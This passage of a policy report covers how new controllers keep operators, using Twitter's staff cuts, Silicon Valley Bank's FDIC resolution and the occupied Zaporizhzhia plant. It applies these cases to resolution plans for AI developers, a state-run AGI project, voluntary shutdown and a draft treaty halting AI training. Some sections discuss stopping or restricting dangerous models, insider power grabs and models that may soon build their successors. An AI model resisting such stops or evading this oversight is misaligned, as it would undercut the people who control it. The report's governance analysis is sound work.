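Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, on 27 October 2022 and got rid of most of its staff within months. The following April, he said the company had gone from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500. This is a rare case of an owner keeping a large online service but parting with most of the people who ran it.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, required the company to report on its safety work. The table gives the company's own figures, from the regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

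| Staff or task | Change since the takeover |
|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff worldwide | Down by a third |
| Safety engineers | Down by 80 per cent |
| Moderators employed directly | Down by more than half |
| Public policy staff | Down by almost 80 per cent |
| Responses to reports of hateful posts | 20 per cent slower |
| Responses to reports of hateful direct messages | 75 per cent slower |

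Twitter stayed online, although many people had predicted its collapse. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) estimated that ordinary English-language posting was 8 per cent higher after the purchase than before. One of the service's failures came in March 2023, when a small change to the interface for outside developers stopped links and images from working across the site. Musk blamed brittle code. Engineers who knew the code might have foreseen the problem, but the company fixed it the same day.

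Twitter's survival is the best evidence in this section against the belief that an owner must keep nearly all the operators. The previous staff had built systems that mostly ran without intervention, and the company could manage with far fewer people once it accepted occasional failures. The smaller staff may also have put off maintenance, which would not show up in a few months of data.

Safety is harder to judge. Hickey and colleagues collected posts from short, randomly chosen periods of each day between January 2022 and June 2023. They kept the posts that contained slurs, then used Google's software for detecting abusive language to remove those that were probably harmless. In a check of 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly hateful.

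The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50 per cent higher after the purchase. Without the worst week, which followed an advertising controversy in April 2023, the increase was 44 per cent. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase in likes on ordinary posts, with 4 per cent in one place, 24 per cent in another, and weekly averages that imply 32 per cent, but all three are less than half the increase for hateful posts.

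The staff cuts cannot explain all of this, because hateful posts began to increase just before Musk took over. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users expected him to relax the rules, but do not claim to know the cause. A US election soon after the purchase may also have contributed.

Musk changed the rules as well as the staff. According to the Australian Computer Society, the company reinstated more than 6,100 banned accounts in Australia, including just under 200 suspended for hateful conduct. In April 2023 it removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260 per cent over the whole period, compared with 42 per cent for racist slurs and 30 per cent for homophobic ones. If too few moderators had been the only problem, the three increases would probably have been more similar. Even a fully staffed team would have had to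 leave up posts that the new rules allowed.

The response times are better evidence of what the cuts did, because answering reports is the safety staff's job. More hateful posts probably meant more reports, so part of the delay may reflect a heavier workload, but the company also had fewer people to handle it. The company otherwise ran normally, so a controller who checked only whether the service was online would have missed the slower responses.

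### Movement between AI developers

Most evidence on staff movement between AI developers is reports about well-known individuals. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, published broader figures in 2025. It found that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic had hired were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

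These figures provide a baseline for judging departures after a takeover. If a third of OpenAI's recruits normally leave within two years, a new controller who lost a third over the same period could not attribute the losses to the change of control. But the baseline may already include people who left because of the 2023 board crisis. Career data also usually depends on what people publish about themselves, which can be late or incomplete, and these figures predate the upheavals of 2026.

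Better figures would separate researchers, operators and safety staff. Developers have the necessary records but little reason to publish them. A regulator could require them to report departures from safety teams, as the eSafety Commissioner required of Twitter.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Kim's rates are a reasonable starting point for a company that buys an AI developer, because the developer's employees are similar to those in his sample. They work in high technology, often hold shares and did not choose the new owner. The buyer should plan for about a third of them to leave in the first year and should worry about losing the best-paid people in the second year. Departures could be higher than Kim's rates suggest, because rivals now compete much harder for AI researchers than most companies competed for engineers between 1990 and 2011.

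The rates are much less useful after a boardroom dismissal, a court order or a government intervention. The employer stays the same, so nobody has to adapt to a different company, but staff may object to the new controller far more strongly than to an ordinary buyer. An average of thousands of separate decisions cannot predict a joint threat to resign like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023.

Waldinger's main lesson also applies to AI developers. A controller that cannot pay both for equipment and to keep an outstanding research group can usually recover sooner from a shortage of equipment. The exception is equipment that the service needs now, because a hospital that relies on a model cannot wait for its owner to find new chips. The effect of losing staff should not last fifty years in AI, because methods change so quickly that a team's detailed knowledge may be out of date in a few years,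 although its ability to attract good people can last longer.

Twitter shows that a controller may be able to run an established service with a small fraction of its former staff. The same would be true of an AI developer that only kept its existing models online, but not of one that kept releasing new models, because each new model can do things that nobody has yet learned to monitor. Twitter's moderators were looking for familiar kinds of abuse, and when they responded late, a hateful post usually just stayed up longer. If a model is helping someone break into computer systems, the same delay could let the attack succeed.

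A new controller should therefore be slower to cut safety staff than other staff, and should measure their work from the first day. The time they take to investigate an alarm is a better warning sign than the number of people still employed, provided the controller knows how long investigations took before the takeover.

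## Keeping operators at failed banks and an occupied nuclear plant

Anyone who takes control of a failed bank or a nuclear plant needs the people who already run it, before there is time to find out which of them to trust. The bank's customers still have to pay wages on Monday morning, and the plant has to cool its fuel continuously. American regulators faced this problem at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 and offered the staff extra pay for a few weeks. The Russian authorities faced it at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which their troops had seized a year earlier. They used threats as well as money, and the plant lost more than half of its workforce.

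### From closure to sale

In the United States, the authority that licensed a bank usually decides when it has failed. That authority closes the bank and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, as receiver. The FDIC then has all the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and executives. This begins resolution, the procedure for taking over a failing bank while keeping its essential services running.

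The FDIC prefers to sell a failed bank immediately. It normally invites bids in secret and takes over on a Friday evening, so the buyer can open the branches on the next working day. If no buyer is ready, it can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that runs the business until a sale. The old shareholders keep only a claim on whatever is left after the receiver pays everyone else, which is usually nothing.

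Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology start-ups. Its customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed it the next morning, before the FDIC could find a buyer. On Sunday the government promised to protect all depositors, including those above the $250,000 insurance limit, and announced that it had removed the senior managers. A bridge bank opened on Monday under Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. On 26 March First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agreed to buy the deposits and loans.

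Many commercial contracts let one side cancel if the other becomes insolvent, but banking law generally stops suppliers from using such clauses against the FDIC as receiver. The bridge bank could therefore keep its software and payment services. Similar protection would be valuable to anyone who took over an AI developer. SpaceX had none when OpenAI proposed to cut off Cursor's access to its models.

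### Forty-five days at one and a half times pay

Within hours of taking over Silicon Valley Bank, the FDIC offered its staff 45 days of employment at one and a half times their salary, according to an email seen by Reuters (*Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work*, 2023). The email, titled "Employee Retention", told staff to keep working remotely while the FDIC enrolled them and sorted out their benefits over the weekend. The bank had employed 8,528 people at the end of 2022.

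An FDIC official would not discuss the terms with CNN but called such offers standard practice (Maruf, 2023, *SVB employees received bonuses hours before bank shutdown, reports say*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg (2023) that asking employees to stay was "one of the first things we do after being named receiver". The exact figures therefore come only from the email, but they are consistent with the agency's public statements.

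For someone earning $120,000 a year, the offer was worth about $22,000, roughly $7,400 more than ordinary pay for the same period. That would not have made up for what many employees had lost on the bank's shares, which had been part of their pay. Fortune (2023) reported that staff stood to lose millions. But the FDIC only had to persuade people to put off looking for another job for a few weeks, when they might otherwise have left at once. They had no unpaid bonus to wait for, because the bank had paid its annual bonuses hours before it closed, according to an Axios report that Maruf cites.

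The FDIC could remove the executives and keep the operators because the people who processed payments had not made the bank's investment decisions. The bank had put too much money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. A controller who suspects that engineers helped to conceal bad safety test results would find it harder to decide whom to keep, because the engineers needed to run the systems may be the ones who took part.

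It is unclear from the news reports how many people accepted. In May 2023, after the 45 days ended, First Citizens dismissed about 500 of the bank's former employees. It also sued HSBC, a British bank, for hiring away more than 40 others. The FDIC's offer had lasted through the search for a buyer, but it did not commit staff to stay with the buyer long term.

### Living wills

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banking groups to write resolution plans, often called living wills, explaining how the group could fail without a government rescue or a wider panic. Separate FDIC rules require large individual banks to prepare for a takeover by the FDIC.

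To write such a plan, a bank first identifies the services that it could not stop without serious harm, such as payments. It then traces each service to the computer systems, suppliers and staff that support it. Rules that the FDIC adopted in 2024 require large banks to identify their key personnel and recommend how to keep them during a resolution. Much of the planning is routine, such as finding out which subsidiary employs the engineer who maintains the payment system. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, administrators in one country discovered that they depended on staff and systems in a part of the group that somebody else controlled.

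There is little evidence on how well the plans work. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banking groups, which then had to improve them, but no American bank of that size has failed since. Silicon Valley Bank submitted its first plan in December 2022, about three months before it collapsed. The plan did not produce a buyer on the first weekend, and the offer to staff followed a routine the FDIC had developed over hundreds of earlier failures. Like the experienced corporate buyers in Kim's research, the agency had often taken over another organization's employees.

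Credit Suisse, a much larger Swiss bank, had a far more detailed plan when it collapsed in the same month. The Swiss authorities instead arranged a sale to a rival, UBS, with government support. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, later concluded that the authorities could have carried out the plan. Officials may prefer almost any sale to trying a complicated plan for the first time. Preparing the plan can still help a buyer, who needs the same information about systems and people.

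The most successful sale that month was of Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, which HSBC bought for £1 over the first weekend. The subsidiary was a small, separate company, so the Bank of England could sell it without first splitting it from its American parent. An AI developer could similarly make itself easier to transfer, for example by creating a separate company, with its own operators and computing contracts, to hold the models that hospitals rely on.

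### Two employers at Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant has six reactors and produced over a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before the war. After Russian troops seized it in March 2022, employees of Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear company, kept running it. The reactors have produced no electricity since September 2022, but their fuel still gives off heat and needs constant cooling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has also kept experts at the plant since that month.

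In October 2022 Russia created its own company to operate the plant. The IAEA reported that employees had to sign contracts with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, to keep their jobs, while Energoatom urged them not to. According to Promote Ukraine, an anonymous employee told Ukrainian journalists that those who signed would earn 1.5 to 2 times their previous pay. If so, Rosatom's offer was at least as generous as the FDIC's.

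Refusing to sign was far more dangerous. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* cites Energoatom's estimate that 2,500 people refused, many of whom are now in hiding. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, has identified at least 78 power plant employees who were illegally detained and tortured or otherwise abused. One employee who refused to cooperate died after being beaten in a police station.

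The staff who stayed at Zaporizhzhia did not know whose orders to follow. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned of "open contradictions regarding the chain of command", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over conflicting instructions for Zaporizhzhia staff*. In December 2022 Energoatom dismissed the Russian-appointed director and named its own, who was not at the plant, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. Obeying one employer meant disobeying the other, and either might later treat disobedience as treason.

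Russia had also detained the plant's Ukrainian director, Ihor Murashov, in autumn 2022. Grossi said his absence had an "immediate and serious impact on decision-making", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Claims to Federalize Ukrainian Nuclear Plant*. The FDIC also removed a bank's chief executive, but a clear successor was in charge by Monday morning.

### Who runs the plant now

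The table combines figures from the IAEA and from the plant's Russian management, which the agency has not always been able to check.

| Date | Staff | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 11,500 | Energoatom ran the plant |
| January 2023 | About 3,000 to 4,000 | The plant had barred people who refused Rosatom contracts |
| Spring 2023 | More than 3,000 with Rosatom contracts | Another 1,000 contracts awaited approval |
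| February 2024 | 4,500, with about 2,000 on site each day | The plant excluded the last Energoatom workers |
| August 2025 | "Relatively stable" during the year | Recruitment was difficult so close to the front line |

IAEA's *Update 209* (2024) reported that by February 2024 the plant's workers were former Energoatom employees who had taken Russian citizenship and people sent from Russia. The management said it had filled every post and that Rosatom normally ran its plants with fewer people than Energoatom did. A shut-down plant also needs fewer staff than a working one, so the fall in staff numbers from 11,500 does not prove that the plant was short of operators.

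The IAEA (2024) did find specific gaps that month. Only 119 of about 260 posts at the training centre were filled, and about half of those staff were new to the plant. When inspectors asked about deposits from a boric acid leak, they learned that the plant no longer had enough staff to clean up such deposits, a job a special department had done before the war. At the first emergency exercise since the invasion, participants seemed to follow a script instead of the procedures and checklists they would need in a real emergency.

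Control room operators are the hardest to replace, because they need individual authorisation and, according to Energoatom, around ten years of training. The company says the plant had 159 licensed operators before the war. Of these, 122 left, 15 stayed but refused Rosatom's contracts, and 22 remain.

The Russian management made up some of the shortage by authorising operators to work on more reactors. In February 2024 it was extending their authorisations to all six reactors after extra simulator training, according to the IAEA's *Update 211* (2024). Many operators still had Ukrainian authorisations and were reportedly getting Russian ones.

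In summer 2025 inspectors counted at least three authorised people in each of the six control rooms, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). That is at least 18 people at a time, too many for 22 operators to provide around the clock. If both counts are right, most of the people in the control rooms have qualifications that Energoatom does not recognise.

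Grossi said in April 2026 that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown" (Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026)). Energoatom says the replacements lack the necessary education and experience, but it wants the plant back and so has a reason to depict its successors as incompetent. Rosatom has the opposite incentive. Grossi's judgement is more independent, but it applies only while the reactors are off.

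That condition may not last, since Russia's nuclear regulator has already issued a ten-year operating licence for a second reactor. Rosatom says the licence confirms that the personnel's qualifications meet Russian standards, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. But a team's success at keeping shut-down reactors cool does not show that it can run them at power.

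### Why duress is a safety problem

One of the IAEA's principles for nuclear safety in wartime is that operators must be able to make decisions "without any undue pressure" (Global Issues, *Ukraine war keeps nuclear safety on a knife-edge, UN watchdog warns*, 2026). The principle is practical as well as humane, because operators have to admit mistakes, contradict their managers and sometimes stop equipment that somebody powerful wants to keep running. An operator who fears arrest for disloyalty has good reason to avoid doing any of these. The IAEA warned in 2022 that the pressure to change employers could affect operating decisions and increase the risk of an accident.

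Pressure also makes it harder for outsiders to discover problems. In 2025 the agency's experts could often talk to the staff about the state of the plant, but security personnel sometimes prevented them from talking openly. Operators too afraid to report a fault could therefore also be too afraid to tell inspectors about their fear.

No nuclear accident has followed, and the war makes it difficult to tell how much harm the duress has done, because it has also caused problems that better contracts would not have prevented. Shortages of spare parts have limited maintenance, and fighting has repeatedly cut the power lines. On 25 November 2026 the plant had to rely on emergency diesel generators for the 28th time, according to Report.az's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Drone strike kills worker at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear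 Power Plant, IAEA says* describes drone attacks that killed two of the plant's employees within two weeks that autumn.

But a plant in this condition depends more on its operators. To save fuel, only four of its 20 diesel generators have started automatically in a power failure since 25 September, according to The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026). Staff have to start the others, so if the plant suddenly needed more than four, the safety of the reactors would depend on how quickly a tired and frightened team reacted.

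Operators will sometimes work for an authority they reject if they are given a choice. Russian troops also occupied the closed Chornobyl plant for about five weeks in 2022, and trapped the employees on duty. Chornobyl NPP, the plant's operator, says 46 employees volunteered to work under the occupation so that the trapped shift could go home. They agreed to look after the site and relieve their colleagues, but did not have to accept Russia as their employer. A new controller that mainly needs safe operation could ask for the same limited commitment and leave arguments about its legitimacy to the courts.

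Energoatom has kept on its payroll many of the Zaporizhzhia operators who escaped, so their expertise would be available if Ukraine recovered the plant. Under a US-backed peace proposal, Ukraine, Russia and the United States would instead run the plant together, but an Energoatom representative said the employees who fled would never work alongside Rosatom employees because they fear Russia's security service.

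### What the two cases have in common with AI

| Condition | Silicon Valley Bank | Zaporizhzhia | AI developer in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A routine the FDIC had used many times | No agreed handover | No public agency with experience of one |
| Authority | One receiver, whose powers the law defines | Two rival employers | Varies, and the parties may dispute it in court |
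| Pay | 1.5 times salary for 45 days | Reportedly 1.5 to 2 times salary | High, and partly in shares |
| Consent | Staff could refuse and leave | Refusal could lead to dismissal or detention | Staff can leave, often for a rival |
| Qualifications | The work resembles that of other banks | Operators need individual authorisation | No official licence for operators |

The two offers were similar, so the size of the pay rise cannot explain why so many more people refused at Zaporizhzhia. The bank's staff, by contrast, had one lawful employer and could safely refuse. Two cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered more, and an invasion arouses feelings that no bank failure could. Still, a controller with a large retention budget and a disputed claim to authority should probably settle the claim before spending the budget.

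Individual licensing gives a new controller a list of the people qualified to do each job. An AI developer has no such list unless its managers have made one. They could record who has restored a service from stored weights, who can approve a change to a safety filter, and who has shut a model down. The list should be based on tests of what people can do rather than on their authorisations, since the Russian management at Zaporizhzhia could change its operators' authorisations much faster than anyone could gain ten years' experience.

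### A resolution plan for an AI developer

A developer could adapt the living will to its own business. The plan would start with the services whose sudden loss could hurt people, such as a model that hospitals use. For each service, it would list the model, data centre, outside suppliers and operators, and name a deputy for anyone whose absence would stop the work. It would also specify who has authority to restrict or stop the model during the transition.

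The developer would have to replace the FDIC's legal powers with contracts. It could ask its cloud provider to promise not to cancel service for, say, 90 days after a failure or a change of control, and set aside enough money to pay for computing and wages during that time. Banks pay into an insurance fund that covers much of the cost of a resolution, but AI developers have no equivalent. In an ordinary bankruptcy, money that the developer had not properly separated from its other assets might go to creditors.

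An untested plan would be of little use. An outside team could try to restore a service using only the documents, and regulators could examine the results as they do with banks. The test would need to be repeated often, because a developer can replace its main model several times a year.

Selling the business would be harder than selling a bank. Thousands of American companies know how to run a bank, but only a few could operate one of the most advanced AI models, and most of them are competitors of the developer that failed. A sale to a competitor might save the service but also concentrate the industry further. The government might also object to a foreign buyer, as China's did with Manus.

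Bank resolution is also designed for authorities that want services to continue. An authority that takes over an AI developer because its model is dangerous may want to stop them. The plan should therefore say which systems need to stay on, which ones operators should switch off first, and how to do both safely. Zaporizhzhia shows the value of a safe state that a smaller team can manage. A model in such a state might still answer a hospital's routine requests but have no access to the internet or to tools that can change other computer systems.

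### A state-run project

If a government combined the leading developers in a single project, it would have to decide who could stop the work and how staff could object. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considered such a project under direct US government control. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features, but took no position on whether centralisation would be wise.

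Her most important proposal is a board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. The board could approve or reject training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Others would prepare for events such as the theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. They would also plan how to use AI in research and develop ways to verify international agreements.

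Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. Letting many people stop training is less dangerous than letting several people direct it, which would be closer to the competing orders at Zaporizhzhia. If one person says stop and another says continue, the project can pause until the board decides. The arrangement would be less suitable for a service that hospitals were using, because a mistaken stop could also cause harm.

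Hastings-Woodhouse also wants urgent warnings to reach the top quickly. Her model is a system the US government set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Under her proposal, staff who disagreed with a decision could use a formal dissent channel. The project would have to resolve each complaint as well as record it, and a representative could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous.

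These protections would matter even more if the staff had nowhere else to work. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government take so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train advanced models, though lawyers dispute this. Staff with no other American employer to go to would face nothing like the violence at Zaporizhzhia, but they could still be discouraged from raising concerns that might cost them their jobs.

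Her seven features don't include a plan for retaining the companies' existing staff. The government would need one, because the safety procedures a board approves still need people to carry them out. It could borrow the FDIC's approach and offer everyone a short, well-paid contract on the first day. During the contract, it could negotiate with the people it wanted to keep and obtain their security clearances, which would take more than forty-five days.

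### Would a rescue plan encourage recklessness?

People who expect somebody else to pay for their losses tend to take more risks. A developer that counted on a government rescue might borrow more for data centres, and its investors might worry less about whether it could repay them.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, mentioned a federal "backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. Sam Altman retreated from the idea, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI could benefit from seeming too important to fail even if no rescue ever came, because lenders and foreign governments would be readier to sign deals and politicians would hesitate to withdraw their support for the industry.

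Leicht doubts that the US government would bail out OpenAI. It rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because of its military importance, and the car makers in 2008 and 2009 because of the jobs at stake. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, and many voters dislike AI. If the company ran out of money, critics would ask why such a vital technology had earned less than promised. Leicht also expects other companies to find uses for OpenAI's chips, data centres and staff.

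He is probably right about the chips. The engineers would find new jobs too, but once scattered across several companies they could not keep the old service running, and its customers might need months to switch. That is a reason to protect the service for a limited time, but not to protect the investors.

Bank resolution makes the same distinction. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their investment and its leaders lost their jobs, while customers could still use their money. If an AI developer had a credible plan for an orderly failure, the government could refuse a bailout more easily, because refusing would no longer mean switching off a hospital's software overnight. But the government also protected Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors, so large customers now have less reason to check whether their bank is sound, and an AI developer's customers might become careless in the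 same way even if it had such a plan.

At an AI developer, the shareholders who ought to bear the losses include the engineers the new controller needs to keep. Wiping out the shares would punish those who took the financial risks, but it would also remove one of the staff's main reasons to stay. The controller would have to offer them cash, or shares in whatever company took over the service. The developer could fund the cash payments in advance and limit them to people the plan names as essential to running or monitoring its systems, leaving out the executives who decided how much to borrow.

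## Staff and knowledge after a shutdown

A resolution plan protects a service that somebody still wants to run. When a developer shuts down permanently, its engineers can go wherever they like. They might restart the same work at a rival within weeks, or they might scatter, retire and gradually forget how they did it. An authority that closes a developer because its models are dangerous has to care which of these happens, though an owner who closes one for lack of money need not.

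### A proposal for voluntary closure

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, an online essay from 2026, calls on any one of the leading developers to close and announce that nobody knows how to make the technology safe. It argues that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would get governments' attention by shutting down, and might convince other developers that they could slow down together. This is its reply to developers, who often say that if they stopped, someone else would build the same thing. Its author doubts that a shutdown would be enough to produce regulation or a general slowdown, but thinks it has a better chance than racing ahead while doing some safety research.

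Readers who commented on the essay found several practical problems, the first being that rivals could hire the staff. OpenAI's directors wanted the company to carry on when they dismissed its chief executive, although one reader thought they had tried to close it and failed. Even so, Microsoft offered jobs to all the staff within three days of the dismissal, and the staff of a closing developer could expect several such offers. If they moved as a group, they would take most of their shared knowledge with them, perhaps to a company that worried less about safety.

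Some staff might refuse to join a rival after a shutdown. Another reader argued that so few people understand this work well that progress would slow noticeably if Anthropic's researchers alone gave it up. There is some evidence of doubts that could lead staff to refuse. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives are divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models, and that some researchers want to pause training. But these people are objecting while they still have jobs, and it would be harder to turn down a rival's offer after their own employer had closed.

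The government might also demand the weights, chips and research on national security grounds and pass them to another contractor. A participant in the discussion guessed that the odds of this were roughly even, but doubted that officials could build an organisation as capable as the one that had closed. A developer could delete its weights before announcing the shutdown, though that would conflict with the reasons for preserving retired models.

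Shareholders have more to lose than they did when the essay appeared. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). By the end of the month, its market value was around $1.3 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Selling the technology to a rival would recover some of that money but defeat the purpose of closing.

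According to the essay, Anthropic could lawfully close because it is a public benefit corporation, OpenAI's position is less certain, and there is hardly a worse excuse for risking everyone's lives than a possible lawsuit. Ordinary investors might be unable to block a closure, because a Delaware company can normally dissolve if its board and a majority of shareholder votes agree, and Anthropic's founders already hold that majority. Investors could still sue the directors afterwards.

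A closed company does no safety research. The essay accepts this loss on the grounds that the research does little to prevent AI systems from taking over. It also offers an alternative: the company could spend its whole budget on safety research and international coordination until the money runs out. Researchers could study existing models and negotiate access to other companies' new ones. This would work for some questions, but a company with large computing bills and no new products would not last long. Rivals would also have little reason to show their best models to people who had just called them reckless.

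The public might also miss the intended message. Readers expected people to say that the company had quit because it could not win, and in Anthropic's case that the White House had beaten it. One reader imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had closed, and that his own company had a new way to make it safe. When someone asked for precedents, the closest anyone could offer was Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, whose owners gave 98 per cent of its stock to a climate non-profit in 2022, but Patagonia is still in business.

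A milder version of the proposal would halt the training of better models and keep serving the existing ones. Anthropic could, for example, stop at Mythos 5 and work on making that model more reliable and harder to misuse. Revenue from existing models would pay the operators and safety staff who would otherwise leave. But that revenue would shrink as rivals released better models, and researchers who wanted to build the next model would leave anyway. A partial halt could also backfire. One reader warned that a company that gave up only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. He suspected that reinforcement learning causes more worrying behaviour than pre-training does.

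Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects closure. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. At the end of November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Anthropic would know it had reached that point. Without a test that others can check, staff and investors can't plan for a closure, and it is difficult to hold anyone to the promise.

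### A draft agreement to halt development

Most of these objections assume that other developers carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which everyone would stop. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival.

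Article IV limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP.

| Training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³, on a model that already exists | Banned |

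Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10²² operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models that were already in use when the institute published the draft.

Existing models could stay in service. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and had published the weights of many, so no government could prevent people from using those. The draft would prevent only large-scale retraining. Operators would therefore keep their jobs, but many researchers who design new models would lose theirs.

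Article VIII would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and "computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". Countries "must not assist, encourage, or share Banned Research", including by teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The drafters say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because better methods would make the limits on computing ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today, the upper limit, would take 10²², the lower limit, in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval.

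Article IX covers people with the relevant skills. The draft estimates that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough for governments to track. American and Chinese officials could interview former researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The article also allows "Monitoring of the employment status and whereabouts of researchers" who once worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields.

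This would place heavy burdens on people who had broken no law when they did the work. An engineer might have to report to a foreign government for decades because of a job she held at 25. The drafters cite as a precedent for secrecy a 1946 US law that made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and they note that the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. They expect most researchers to obey the law and want steady work. They are probably right, so offering other work is at least as important as surveillance.

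The exemption for existing models has also become harder to defend. In 2025 the drafters judged that those models could not do much to help create a superintelligence. They warned that if governments waited until AI could substantially automate AI research, they would need to control both the training and the running of models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that by November 2026 Amodei thought models could not yet build their own successors without human help but might do so in the near future. If a halt dispersed the researchers but left such models running, the models might retain much of the researchers' ability.

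### Whether knowledge decays

If a halt lasted for decades, governments might not have to watch former researchers the whole time, because unused skills fade. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the bomb and the recollections of its designers to argue that if design ceased and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work rather than just copy it.

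The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, underestimated how much of this practical skill they would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not taken seriously. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but still took four years to test a copy, partly because it was short of uranium.

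The same thing happened with Fogbank, even though the United States had already mastered the process. The country made this classified material until the 1980s for the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains them, no longer knew how to make it. According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency had identified Fogbank as one of the programme's main risks and planned for it, but the problem still delayed the refurbishment by a year and added nearly $70 million to the cost.

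Los Alamos later published an explanation that the process had depended on an impurity in the raw material, which modern purification removed from the new plant's supply. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing all of them before they retired would not have revealed this, though samples of the old raw material might have.

Losing the knowledge of how to produce Fogbank made the work slower and more expensive, but did not prevent it. A rich government that had the original warheads to examine recovered the process for a sum that is small by the standards of nuclear weapons. Anyone who relies on lost knowledge to enforce a halt should expect it only to delay a restart, which gives inspectors time to notice.

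Knowledge of AI would probably decay more slowly. Researchers have published many of their methods, and under the draft agreement thousands of people could keep training small models, so the basic skills would survive. The most likely loss is know-how that only a few companies have, such as how to keep a training run going across tens of thousands of chips when some fail every day.

The decay of staff knowledge would not affect existing models. Unlike a warhead, whose materials age, a file of weights can be copied perfectly for as long as anyone keeps it. A thief with the weights and enough chips needs someone who can run a model, which is a much more common skill than training one.

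### Looking after what remains

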